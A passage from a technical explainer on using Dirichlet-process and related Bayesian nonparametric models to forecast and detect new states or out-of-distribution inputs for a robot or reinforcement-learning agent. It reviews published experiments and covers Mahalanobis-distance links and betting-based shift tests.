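But a state known from another floor isn't always safe. The robot may have often seen a moving forklift in the ground-floor loading bay, but one on the fifth floor would be alarming, and the robot's usual response might be wrong there. The model gives only the probability of meeting a known state on a new floor, so the owner still has to decide which states are dangerous on which floors.

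### New floors bring more new states than old ones

Once the robot has explored its floors, it very rarely encounters a new state. *Review of Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes and Infinite HMMs* (Harati, 2012) shows that the number of distinct states grows with the logarithm of the number of contexts, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of visits in each. This is because the number of tables on a floor grows logarithmically with visits, and the number of states grows logarithmically with tables.

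With $\alpha = 5$ and $\gamma = 2$, we expect about 8 distinct states after 200 visits to each of five floors. Ten times as many visits to the same floors would raise this to about 9, while 200 visits to each of fifty floors would raise it to about 13. An owner who accepts this prior should expect most new states to come from new places. If the building's states have a heavy tail, the forecast for familiar floors will be too low, as it was for the single Dirichlet process. A hierarchy of Pitman–Yor processes is one possible remedy.

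Teh and colleagues used articles from a machine learning conference to test the value of sharing states. Each article was a context, and the shared states were topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. The models were trained on up to 80 articles from the conference's computer vision section and 80 from a different section, then had to predict the words in 47 other computer vision articles. Of the three models compared, one ignored the different section, one combined the two sections, and one gave each section its own process, with both processes drawing topics from a shared pool.

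The model with a process for each section predicted best throughout. The model that pooled both sections beat the one that ignored the other section when there were fewer than about 14 vision articles to learn from, but did worse after that because the differences between the sections began to matter. With more than 20 vision articles, the model that ignored the other section predicted nearly as well as the best one. Sharing therefore helped most when there were few vision articles, which is like the robot having barely visited a floor.

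The benefit also depended on which section supplied the extra articles. Those about applications helped most and those about learning theory helped least, which makes sense because vision research is mostly applied. The basic model doesn't account for such differences in advance, because it treats contexts as exchangeable. Its forecast for the robot's first visit to a basement full of machinery is the same 5% as for a sixth floor of offices. An owner who knows the floors differ could add another level to the hierarchy, with a pool for office floors and a pool for service floors, both drawing from a pool for the whole building.

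### Each state as a context for the next

What the robot sees next depends on where it is now as well as on the floor, so we can instead use each state as the context for the next one. Then $n_j$ is the number of times the robot has left state $j$, and the model's predictions no longer require full exchangeability, which seemed doubtful for a robot.

*The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, by Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen, developed this idea for states that nobody observes directly. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a system moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. For example, the robot's hidden state might be "near the lifts", and its observations might be noisy sensor readings. The infinite version has no limit on the number of hidden states.

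The model draws each transition in two stages. From state $i$, the system usually repeats one of its earlier transitions, with probability proportional to how often it has made that transition. Otherwise, the next state comes from what Beal and colleagues call an oracle. The oracle picks a known state with probability proportional to how often it has picked that state before, or a new state with probability proportional to $\gamma$. Teh and colleagues later showed that this is equivalent to the restaurant franchise, so the oracle's counts are the table counts.

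Without the oracle, the system would never return to any state. A new state has no earlier transitions to repeat, so a separate Dirichlet process would always send the system from there to another new state. With the numbers used for the fifth floor, the oracle gives the system about a 95% chance of going from a new state to a known one.

If the robot has left the lift lobby 20 times, the same numbers give a 1% chance that it next enters a state it has never been in and a 5% chance that it enters a known state that has never followed the lobby. The second case could be harmless, but it could also mean that someone has picked the robot up and moved it.

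Beal and colleagues also add imaginary transitions from each state to itself, because many systems stay in one state for a while. Five of these would reduce the robot's chances from 1% to about 0.8% and from 5% to about 4.2%.

One test of whether the model could find the right number of states used 30 copies of the sequence ABCDEFEDCB. The sequence has only six distinct letters, but a model needs ten hidden states to predict it perfectly, because a C on the way up leads to D and a C on the way down leads to B. Runs of the algorithm started with anywhere from 1 to 128 states, and every run settled on 10, with occasional excursions to 9 and 11.

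A sequence of letters from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* has no obviously correct number of states. Teh and colleagues trained the infinite model on 20 sentences and found that it predicted new sentences better than ordinary hidden Markov models with any number of states from 1 to 60. Over 1,000 samples from the posterior, the number of states it used varied between about 25 and 50. This suggests that the model can predict well without determining how many states there are, or therefore exactly when each one first appeared.

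### An agent that sees its state only indirectly

A robot also chooses its actions. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a hidden Markov model in which the next state depends on both the current state and the agent's action, and the agent receives rewards. The agent never sees its state, so it has to work out which state it is probably in from its past actions and observations.

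*The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009) removed the limit on the number of states in this model too. Each pair of state and action has its own Dirichlet process, and all the processes draw states from one shared pool. The chance of a new state therefore depends on which action the agent takes. With $\alpha = 5$ and a 5% chance that a new table takes a new state, an action the robot has tried twice from its current state has a 3.6% chance of leading to an entirely new state. After 200 tries, the chance is 0.12%.

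The agent can't plan with infinitely many states, so it models only those it believes it has visited and represents all the others with a single catch-all state. Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the transition probabilities from a visited state to other visited states add up to less than 1, and that the catch-all state receives the remainder. On average, this remainder is the chance that the next state is new to the agent. Since the agent knows nothing about the unvisited states, it assumes that their rewards and observations match the average under its prior. This assumption makes planning easier, but it would be a poor one for a robot that hasn't yet visited the edge of a staircase, unless its prior allowed for such dangers.

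### What the experiments found

Doshi-Velez first tested the model on a corridor of six positions in which only the two ends looked different from the rest. The agent's moves worked 95% of the time, and its observations were correct 85% of the time. Early on, the agent inferred three states, one for each end and one for everything in between. As it learned how many steps were needed to cross the corridor, it divided the middle into more states and eventually inferred all six.

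The corridor had not changed, and the agent had been through the middle many times before it counted those positions as separate states. A new hidden state can therefore mean that the agent has learned to tell familiar situations apart, and an alarm based on the number of hidden states would wrongly flag those situations as new.

An agent can also make the opposite error. In another version, the corridor split into upper and lower branches that looked and behaved identically. The agent never inferred separate states for them, so its first trip down the lower branch would not have counted as new. This didn't hurt its performance, because the difference between the branches never mattered.

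In a game with three doors, the agent had to cope with a reward in a new place. Two doors had tigers behind them, with a penalty of 100, and the other had a reward of 10. The agent could listen before choosing, which identified the safe door 85% of the time. For the first 100 rounds, the reward was always behind door 1 or door 2, and the agent learned never to open door 3. When the reward began to appear behind door 3 as well, the agent's results dipped and then recovered.

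Doshi-Velez and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2012 and found that the agent used more states after the change. The new states helped it adapt, but like the simpler priors, this model assigns no probability to a change in the game itself. It treats the reward behind door 3 as a rare state that was always possible. Versions whose probabilities vary over time avoid this.

Doshi-Velez also tested the agent on five standard problems, with 200 rounds of learning followed by 100 rounds of testing. The comparison agents sampled the same way but had a fixed number of states, either the true number or ten times as many. Higher rewards are better, and rewards can be compared only within a row.

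| Problem | True number of states | States inferred | Reward, infinite POMDP | Reward, true number | Reward, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 | 4.24 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 6,508 | 7,267 | 6,843 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −13 | −51 | −67 |
| Dialogue | 51 | 2 | −1,009 | −1,326 | Did not finish |

The infinite POMDP usually did about as well as the agent that knew the true number of states, or better, but it often used far fewer states. In the dialogue problem, it inferred only 2 of the 51 states and still earned more reward than the agent that knew the true number. A smaller model makes planning faster, but it is less promising as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because the agent could have entered dozens of states for the first time without counting any of them as new.

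The 2012 experiments covered 12 problems with between 2 and 896 states, and each trial lasted 7,500 steps. The infinite POMDP again matched or beat an agent given the true number of states, though every method did poorly on the largest problems. It also beat a model built from Pitman–Yor processes, in which the last action and observation completely determined the next state. This surprised Doshi-Velez and colleagues, because similar models had done better than hidden Markov models at pure prediction. They suspected that the Pitman–Yor model needed better inference methods, so the result isn't strong evidence against using a discount in a hierarchy.

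All these tests measured reward, so they show that an agent can act well without a list of states, but not whether the probabilities it gave to new states were accurate. Checking that would require comparing those probabilities with how often new states appeared.

### Deciding afterwards what was new

When states are hidden, the robot has to infer whether a state is new rather than look it up in its record, and its answer may change as more observations arrive.

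Suppose a robot's sensors can give 16 different readings, and its prior treats all 16 as equally likely in a new state. Each known state has produced 84 readings, none of them a 7. The robot assigns a 1% chance to entering a new state next, and the next reading is a 7. A new state would produce a 7 with probability 1/16. Each known state would produce it with probability 1/100, because the prior adds one imaginary observation of each reading to the 84 real ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the robot is in a new state rises from 1% to only about 6%, so the 7 is still much more likely to be an unusual reading from a known state.

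If the robot stays in the same state and gets another 7, the probability rises to about 27%. After several more 7s, a new state would be the better explanation, and the robot would conclude that it had probably been in one since the first 7. By then it might already have acted several times as if it were somewhere familiar.

This result depends a good deal on the prior for readings. If the sensors could give 160 different readings and the prior still treated them as equally likely, a new state would produce a 7 with probability 1/160. The imaginary observations would also lower the probability of a 7 in each known state, but only to 1/244. The first 7 would then raise the probability of a new state from 1% to only 1.5%. A vague prior can therefore make new states harder to recognise, because it spreads the probability in a new state over many readings that didn't occur.

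The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate, so these agents approximate it with random samples. The 2012 agent kept ten sampled models. A new state with a true posterior probability of 6% has about a 54% chance of being missing from all ten. After its first 250 steps, the agent resampled its models only every 100 steps. Between resamplings, it changed only the models' weights, so it could not give a new state its own parameters until the next resampling.

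Samples can also be too similar to one another. The original method, Gibbs sampling, revises the hidden states one at a time. Tripuraneni, Gu and colleagues (2015) describe it as slow to mix, meaning it needs many rounds to move between different explanations of the data. If two situations that should be separate states share a label, the sampler may take a long time to split them.

The infinite POMDP uses a faster method called beam sampling, which revises the whole sequence of states together. At each step it draws a random threshold and ignores any transition whose probability is below it, leaving finitely many states to consider. *Beam Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Van Gael, Saatci and colleagues, 2008) reports that the method typically outperforms Gibbs sampling and is more robust. Still, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that their ten models often agreed on the best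 action, and they could not tell whether the data left little uncertainty or the sampler had failed to find good alternatives. In the second case, an agent could be confident that a state was familiar because it had never considered an explanation in which the state was new.

The concentrations raise a similar problem, because the new-state forecast depends directly on both. For the fifth floor, doubling $\gamma$ from 2 to 4 raises the chance of a state new to the robot from 1% to 1.9%, if the number of tables stays at 38. Doubling $\alpha$ from 5 to 10 raises it to about 1.7%, although a larger $\alpha$ would also imply more tables, offsetting part of the increase. Doshi-Velez and colleagues fixed their concentrations in advance and report that the choice made relatively little difference as long as the sampler started with few states, which may be true of the effect on reward.

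Teh and colleagues instead give both concentrations vague priors and learn them along with everything else. Given the number of tables, the evidence about $\gamma$ comes from the number of distinct states, as it did for $\theta$ with a single process. But when the states are hidden, that number must also be estimated. If one sample divides the robot's history into 6 states and another into 9, with 38 tables in both, the best-fitting values of $\gamma$ are about 1.8 and 3.4. The corresponding forecasts for the fifth floor are 0.9% and 1.6%.

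## Judging whether a particular input is new

The robot's 1.1% forecast comes from the record alone, so on visit 1,001 it is the same whether the robot meets an empty corridor or a flooded one. An alarm that compared the forecast with a threshold would go off for both or for neither. To flag only the flooded corridor, the robot needs a number that depends on the input.

If the software has already labelled the input, the robot can check whether that label is in its record. Raw sensor readings are harder to judge because they are continuous. A microphone that measures noise to many decimal places will almost never give the same reading twice. If each exact reading were a state, the Good–Turing estimate would stay at 100% however long the record became, so the software has to group similar readings.

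### How grouping changes the count

Suppose the noise readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 decibels, and the software cuts the scale into groups of equal width. A group with probability $p_j$ has a chance of $(1-p_j)^n$ of being absent from $n$ readings, so the expected missing mass is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$. For 1,000 readings, this gives:

| Width of each group | Expected distinct groups | Expected groups with one reading | Expected chance of a new group |
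|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decibels | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.08% |
| 1 decibel | 58 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 decibels | 373 | 122 | 12% |
| 0.01 decibels | 873 | 759 | 76% |

The building and the readings are the same in every row, and each forecast is correct for its own groups. A sensible width depends on which differences should change the robot's behaviour, and that cannot be determined from the readings alone.

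Grouping can also hide a change completely. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to navigate a 12-by-4 grid. During training, the agent always started in the left half and its goal was in the right half. They then tested it with the start and goal on opposite sides. If a state is the agent's cell, there are at most 48 states, and a trained agent has probably visited most of them, so the swap brings almost nothing new. If a state also includes the goal's cell, every state after the swap is new, because the goal was never on the left during training.

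Fixed groups also have arbitrary edges. With groups 10 decibels wide, readings of 49.9 and 50.1 could fall in different groups while 50.1 and 59.9 fall in the same one.

### Scoring an input with a mixture

A Dirichlet process mixture removes the fixed edges. Each state becomes a cluster, which is a probability distribution over readings, and clusters can overlap. Before the next reading arrives, cluster $k$ has probability $n_k/(n+\theta)$ and a new cluster has probability $\theta/(n+\theta)$, as in the Chinese restaurant process. Once the reading $x$ arrives, Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these by the probability density of $x$ under that cluster:

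$$\text{weight of cluster } k = n_k\, p(x \mid \text{data in } k), \qquad \text{weight of a new cluster} = \theta\, p(x).$$

Here $p(x \mid \text{data in } k)$ is the density predicted for the next reading from cluster $k$, given its readings so far. The other density, $p(x)$, is called the prior predictive density. It averages over all the clusters that the prior allows, since nobody has yet seen a reading from the new one. Dividing by the total weight gives

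$$P(\text{new cluster} \mid x) = \frac{\theta\, p(x)}{\theta\, p(x) + \sum_k n_k\, p(x \mid \text{data in } k)}.$$

Suppose the robot has 60 readings from quiet corridors, with a mean of 40 decibels, and 39 from the lobby, with a mean of 60 decibels. Readings within a cluster have a standard deviation of 3 decibels. The prior for the centre of a new cluster is a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. With $\theta = 1$, the forecast chance that the next reading will come from a new cluster is 1/100, or 1%.

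The next reading is 70 decibels. Its density under the lobby cluster is about 0.00058, which gives a weight of $39 \times 0.00058 = 0.0226$. The corridor cluster's weight is negligible. A reading from a new cluster has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 3^2}$, or about 20.2, so the density at 70 is 0.0121, and with $\theta = 1$ the weight is also 0.0121. The probability of a new cluster is $0.0121/(0.0121 + 0.0226)$, or 35%. It would have been 99.7% for a reading of 75 and 0.2% for a reading of 40.

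If the model is right, the scores average 1% over many readings, the same as the forecast, although individual scores range from almost 0 to almost 100%. The model's density for the next reading is the total weight divided by $n+\theta$. Multiplying this density by the score, which is the probability of a new cluster given the reading, gives $\theta\,p(x)/(n+\theta)$. This integrates to $\theta/(n+\theta)$, which is the forecast.

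The score does not show whether the distribution has changed. The window cleaners' first visit could get a high score without any such change, and the night shift's dark corridors would get low scores however often they appeared, because they are already in the record.

### The prior for clusters nobody has seen

The score depends on the prior for new clusters, and the record contains little direct evidence about such clusters. The table repeats the noise example with three priors for the centre of a new cluster. The first uses the mean and standard deviation of the 99 readings, the second is the prior used above, and the third is much vaguer.

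| Reading | Mean 47.9, s.d. 10.2 | Mean 50, s.d. 20 | Mean 50, s.d. 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 50 decibels | 39% | 26% | 3.4% |
| 70 decibels | 16% | 35% | 8.0% |
| 75 decibels | 98% | 99.7% | 99% |

The three priors give similar results for the clear cases, 40 and 75, but different results for 50 and 70, which are both 10 decibels from the nearest cluster. The first prior ranks 50 and 70 in the opposite order from the other two because it makes a new cluster near 70 fairly unlikely. An owner who flags inputs at 30% would flag 50 under the first prior, 70 under the second and neither under the third.

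As with hidden states, a vague prior makes new clusters harder to recognise, and the problem is much worse when an input consists of many numbers. Making the prior ten times wider in each of 512 dimensions divides $p(x)$ by roughly $10^{512}$ near the prior's centre, so the prior's width matters far more than any ordinary change in $\theta$.

### The link with Mahalanobis distance

A trained image classifier turns an image into features, a list of several hundred numbers, and uses them to choose a class. A common way to detect unfamiliar images is to measure how far their features are from those of the training classes. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows that one such score is close to a Dirichlet process mixture's estimate of how likely an input is to be new.

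The squared Mahalanobis distance from class $k$ is

$$\text{MD}_k(x) = (x - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of the class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. With one feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so a reading of 70 decibels is at a squared distance of $(10/3)^2$, or 11.1, from the lobby cluster. The relative Mahalanobis score compares this with $\text{MD}_0$, the same distance measured from the mean of all the training data, using their overall covariance:

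$$C(x) = \max_k \left[\text{MD}_0(x) - \text{MD}_k(x)\right].$$

A low score suggests that the image is new, because no class explains its features much better than a single bell curve fitted to all the data.

To see the connection, we rearrange the mixture formula into the odds that $x$ belongs to a known cluster. Let $\bar n$ be the average number of training examples per cluster. Then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{known} \mid x)}{P(\text{new} \mid x)} = \log \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\bar n} e^{\lambda_k} - \log \frac{\theta}{\bar n}, \qquad \lambda_k = \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{data in } k)}{p(x)}.$$

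Only the first term depends on the input. The second is a fixed threshold, set by $\theta$.

If the clusters are Gaussian, each log density is a constant minus half a squared Mahalanobis distance. So $\lambda_k$ is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}[\text{MD}_0(x) - \text{MD}_k(x)]$ plus a constant, which is the quantity inside the relative Mahalanobis score. This approximation requires the clusters to share the same covariance and have enough examples to estimate their centres accurately. The centres must also be spread much more widely than the examples within a cluster, so that $p(x)$ has nearly the same covariance as the prior for the centres. The formal result also assumes clusters of equal size and a prior fitted to the training data.

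Even then, the two scores differ because the mixture adds up the evidence from every cluster, while the distance score uses only the best match. With $K$ clusters, this can change the log-odds by up to $\log K$. For 1,000 classes, that is a factor of 1,000 in the odds, reached only if every class explains the image equally well. Linderman and colleagues regard the sum as an advantage. In the noise example, a reading of 50 lies between the two clusters. The corridor is the better match, so the distance score would ignore the lobby, even though the lobby accounts for about 40% of the weight on known clusters.

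### When classes have different shapes

The derivation explicitly assumes a shared covariance, and this assumption can be relaxed. Noise might vary by 8 decibels in the lobby and by only 2 in a corridor, so a reading 6 decibels above the average would be ordinary in the lobby but strange in the corridor. Linderman and colleagues found that the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, differ in covariance by more than sampling error would explain.

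They tried three mixtures that give each class its own covariance. The full version estimates the whole covariance matrix. The diagonal version ignores correlations between features within a class. The coupled diagonal version adds one factor per class that raises or lowers all its variances together, because the data showed this pattern. In each version the classes share a prior, so the estimates for classes with few examples also use data from the others.

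In simulations with ten clusters of 20 points each, these mixtures beat the distance score by the widest margin when the clusters differed greatly in shape. A simpler method, which estimates each cluster's covariance separately, worked well only when every cluster had plenty of points.

The results on real images were mixed. The OpenOOD benchmark uses three sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet. It pairs each set with "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the familiar ones, and "far" unfamiliar images, which resemble them less. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

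| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.4 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.8 | 92.4 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 92.7 |
| Mixture, full | 90.6 | 93.5 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 70.7 | 86.3 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1 | 90.9 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 90.9 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.3 | 90.7 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 90.7 |

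The first two rows are nearly identical, as the theory predicts. The full version does best on CIFAR-10, by about one percentage point, but is far behind on ImageNet. With 768 features, each class's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and Linderman and colleagues think the model overfits. Its detection of unfamiliar inputs stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions.

The diagonal versions were slightly better than the distance score at detecting near outsiders on ImageNet but clearly worse at detecting far ones. They also classified fewer familiar ImageNet images correctly, about 76.5% compared with 80.4%. On CIFAR-100, separate covariances did not help, and a simple score based on the classifier's confidence did slightly better on near outsiders, at 80.6%.

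The AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the images. Changing $\theta$ shifts every image's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect these results. The results therefore don't show whether images given a 35% probability of being new are new 35% of the time, which an owner would need to know to take the probability literally.

The older Mahalanobis score does not subtract $\text{MD}_0$, so it has no counterpart to the prior predictive density. On CIFAR-100, it detected near outsiders with an AUROC of 58.9%, compared with 80.2% for the relative score. The choice of prior has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Linderman and colleagues improved the shared-covariance mixture on ImageNet by basing the prior on the covariance of all the data, while their CIFAR tests used the covariance of the class means.

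### What the features leave out

A score based on features can't distinguish two inputs with the same features. Suppose the robot's network learned to ignore lighting because lighting made no difference to daytime deliveries. A dark corridor and a lit one might then have almost the same features, and the mixture would assign the dark corridor to a known cluster with high confidence.

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, for a different detector that also takes its inputs from an intermediate layer of a classifier. They look for a layer that keeps familiar and unfamiliar images at least some minimum distance apart. The raw images always differ, but they have too many dimensions for the method to handle directly. A later layer is easier to work with but may have merged images that the detector needs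 to tell apart.

Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because they can be arbitrarily close together. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates them. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example, and given enough training examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Detection is also learnable if the densities are smooth enough. The mixture relies on a stronger assumption, that each cluster's features follow a bell curve, and Linderman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

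The way the features are represented can affect how the methods compare. Linderman and colleagues first rescaled and rotated the ImageNet features so that the diagonal versions would fit them better. With the original features, the coupled diagonal version's AUROC for near outsiders was 79.5%, slightly below the relative Mahalanobis score's 80.0%. Its advantage on that test therefore depended on the rescaling and rotation. Such transformations barely change the distance score.

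### Ensembles of value estimates

An agent's network usually has a different purpose from an image classifier's, such as estimating the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Sedlmeier and colleagues used uncertainty about these values as a sign that a state was unfamiliar. Their network had ten output branches, each trained on a different random selection of the agent's experience. The branches' estimates should be similar for situations they have all been trained on and differ for others.

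This worked in the swapped grid. Average disagreement was higher there than in the original grid throughout 10,000 training episodes, and it fell in the original as the agent gained experience. Adding a fixed, untrained random network to the branches as a kind of prior widened the gap between the two grids.

The other method tested, dropout, switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the answer varies. It was unreliable because its uncertainty estimate sometimes rose as training continued, and at some stages was higher in the familiar grid than in the swapped one.

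These early results come from one small environment, but they illustrate a general limit of the approach. Disagreement about value is only indirect evidence that a state is new. If every branch happened to give a new state the same value, the agent would treat it as familiar.

### Predicting what happens next

Agents can also test their expectations against what happens after they act. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) did this with a four-legged robot. A Gaussian process is another nonparametric Bayesian prior, over functions. Here the unknown function maps the robot's position, heading and speed commands to its next position and heading.

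A robot was recorded for ten minutes as it walked in circles on flat ground. During later walks, a monitor simulated 20 possible paths for the next three seconds and compared them with the path the robot actually took. The monitor treated a large average error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It had no information about the ground, so it could detect rocks only by their effect on the robot's movement.

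The monitor flagged 1.8% of time steps during normal walking, compared with 67% when a rope pulled on the robot, 64% on rocky ground and 79% when someone poked the robot with a pole. The last three figures are not detection rates, because the disturbances did not affect every step. For example, the rope was slack for part of each circle, and the monitor was right not to flag those steps.

The result depended heavily on the prior. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that sets how much the robot's movement in one situation reveals about its movement in another. Marco and colleagues had designed a kernel from the walking data. With a standard kernel, the monitor flagged 87% of the steps in normal walking, too many for a useful alarm. They also rescaled the errors after the experiments, using data from all the conditions, and then flagged everything above the halfway point, whereas a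 working robot would have to choose its threshold in advance.

### A detector with a guarantee

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, wanted one detector for two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent reaches a state it rarely or never saw in training. In the second, the states look the same but the environment responds differently, for example because gravity has changed. By the definition used here, the second is out-of-distribution, while the first may be a rare state from the original distribution.

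The method uses five neural networks, each trained to compress and then reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Transitions that were common in training should have small reconstruction errors. After training, the method sets a threshold based on the errors for further transitions from the same environment. The detector flags a transition if all five networks' errors reach that threshold.

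The detector can therefore flag situations that are familiar but unpredictable. If a door is open half the time, no network can reliably predict whether it will be open next time. Prashant and colleagues intend this, because they also want to detect randomness that more experience cannot remove. An owner who wants to know only whether something is new would consider such a flag a false alarm.

The method guarantees that the detector catches a chosen proportion of the transitions it should, say 95%. It does this by setting the threshold so that only the smallest 5% of the recorded errors fall below it. A single network would then also flag 95% of ordinary transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree would reduce this to about 77% if their errors were independent, but the rate would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed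 detection rate brings many false alarms.

The guarantee also needs an assumption about unobserved transitions, because the recorded errors all come from the training environment and can't show how large errors will be elsewhere. For a single network, the 95% rate follows if unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as ordinary ones. This assumption isn't enough for five networks that must all agree. If unfamiliar errors were only as large as ordinary ones and the networks' errors were independent, the detector would catch only about 77% of unfamiliar transitions. Conformal methods more often control the rate of false alarms, which needs no such assumption because ordinary transitions are available for calibration.

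### Comparing detectors for agents

Prashant and colleagues compared their method with four earlier detectors in four simulated environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They ran 1,000 episodes without changes, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions and 500 with altered physics. They report the area under the curve, which has the same scale as the AUROC above, for each detector on the tasks it was designed to handle. The table averages their results over the four environments.

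| Detector | What it uses | Rare states | Altered physics | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition estimation (2025) | Reconstruction errors | 84% | 75% | 78% |
| DEXTER | Features of a time series | – | 58% | 79% |
| PEDM | Predictions of the next state | – | 71% | 71% |
| UBOOD | Dropout | 83% | 56% | – |
| MC-DC | Random removal of connections | 63% | 64% | – |

The new method is the most consistent, but its lead is small in two of the three columns. DEXTER beat it on disturbed actions in three of the four environments, and UBOOD beat it at finding rare states in one. Prashant and colleagues emphasise an overall score in which their method comes first everywhere. That score averages different tasks for different detectors, so the separate columns give a fairer comparison.

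UBOOD, from the same group as the swapped-grid experiment, shows how uncertainty about value can mislead. It scored only 38% when the physics changed for a simulated four-legged robot. A score below 50% means the detector's uncertainty tended to be lower in the altered environment than in the original. A network can have low uncertainty about the value of a familiar-looking state even though the environment no longer responds as it did in training.

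The detectors may be better at spotting altered physics than their scores suggest. Prashant and colleagues chose the altered values at random from ranges that included the original values. For the four-legged robot, they multiplied its joint forces by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, so some of the changes were probably too small to matter.

None of these tests on agents included a Dirichlet process mixture. Sedlmeier and colleagues compared neural network methods, and Marco and colleagues compared two Gaussian process models. Linderman and colleagues tested their mixtures on simulated points and on images, using training examples with known classes. An agent may have no known classes, in which case it would also have to infer the clusters, and its inputs depend on its earlier actions. The results from Linderman and colleagues therefore don't show whether a mixture would work better or worse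 for an agent than the detectors already designed for agents.

It would be fairly simple to run a mixture in the same four environments, using either the states themselves or the features of the agent's network. To detect altered physics, the mixture would need to score pairs of successive states, since each state can look normal by itself. The test could check the probabilities as well as the ranking, because in unchanged environments the scores over a long run should add up to roughly the number of new clusters the agent meets.

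## When the distribution itself changes

An exchangeable prior rules out a change in the distribution, but an owner can still suspect one if the prior's forecasts turn out badly wrong.

### Counting new states against the forecast

Suppose the robot's next 100 visits bring six new states. Under the Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$, the expected number is

$$\sum_{i=1000}^{1099} \frac{10.9}{10.9+i} \approx 1.03.$$

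The probability of six or more is about 0.06% (0.07% by the Poisson approximation). It rises to about 0.13% if $\theta$ is 12.7, which is also consistent with the record.

Under a Pitman–Yor process with $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the expected number of new states is about 2.5, and the probability of six or more is a little under 5%. An owner using this prior would not find six new states very odd. But this prior fits the robot's record badly, and the version that fits well, with $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.22$, gives a probability of about 0.08%. Over a stretch as short as 100 visits, priors with the same current forecast give about the same probability of six or more new states, even if their tails differ.

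The owner can also run the test without choosing a prior. If all 1,100 visits are exchangeable, the last 100 can be treated as a random sample of them. Suppose each of the six new states appeared once, and ten of the 11 states seen once in the first 1,000 visits were not seen again. The combined record has 16 states with a single visit. A random 100 visits would include about 1.5 of those 16 on average, and would include six or more about 0.2% of the time.

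### Testing after every visit

Suppose the owner raises an alarm after five or more new states in 100 visits. Under the Dirichlet process, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4%. If a change in the building raised the chance of a new state to 5% per visit, the alarm would go off within the first 100 visits 56% of the time. If the chance rose only to 2%, it would go off 5% of the time.

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each block of visits has a 1% chance of producing one, an owner who tests 100 separate blocks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

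Betting avoids this problem. The owner starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets before each visit that the chance of a new state is five times the forecast. A new state multiplies the capital by 5, and any other visit reduces it by about 4%. If the forecast is right, these bets are fair, so the expected capital after each visit equals the capital before it. This makes the capital a martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), a martingale that starts at 1 and can't go negative has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$. If the owner raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs or how often they look.

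Six new states in 100 visits would raise the capital to about 290 and set off this alarm. Five would raise it to only about 55, which is not enough, because a test that can be checked at any time needs stronger evidence than one checked only once, at a planned time. One new state, the number the prior expects, would lower the capital to about 0.07.

### Alarms without a shift and shifts without an alarm

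Both tests can give false alarms in an unchanged building because one visit depends on another. Suppose the robot finds new states in groups of three, by entering rooms it hasn't explored. An average of one new state per 100 visits then means about one such room per 300 visits. Entering two such rooms is enough to find six new states, and the probability of entering two or more in 100 visits is about 4.7%, more than 70 times the probability calculated for independent visits.

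The opposite failure occurs with the night shift, when dark corridors become common. No new states appear, so the capital only shrinks. To detect this change, the owner needs a test that also responds to familiar states.

### Betting against exchangeability

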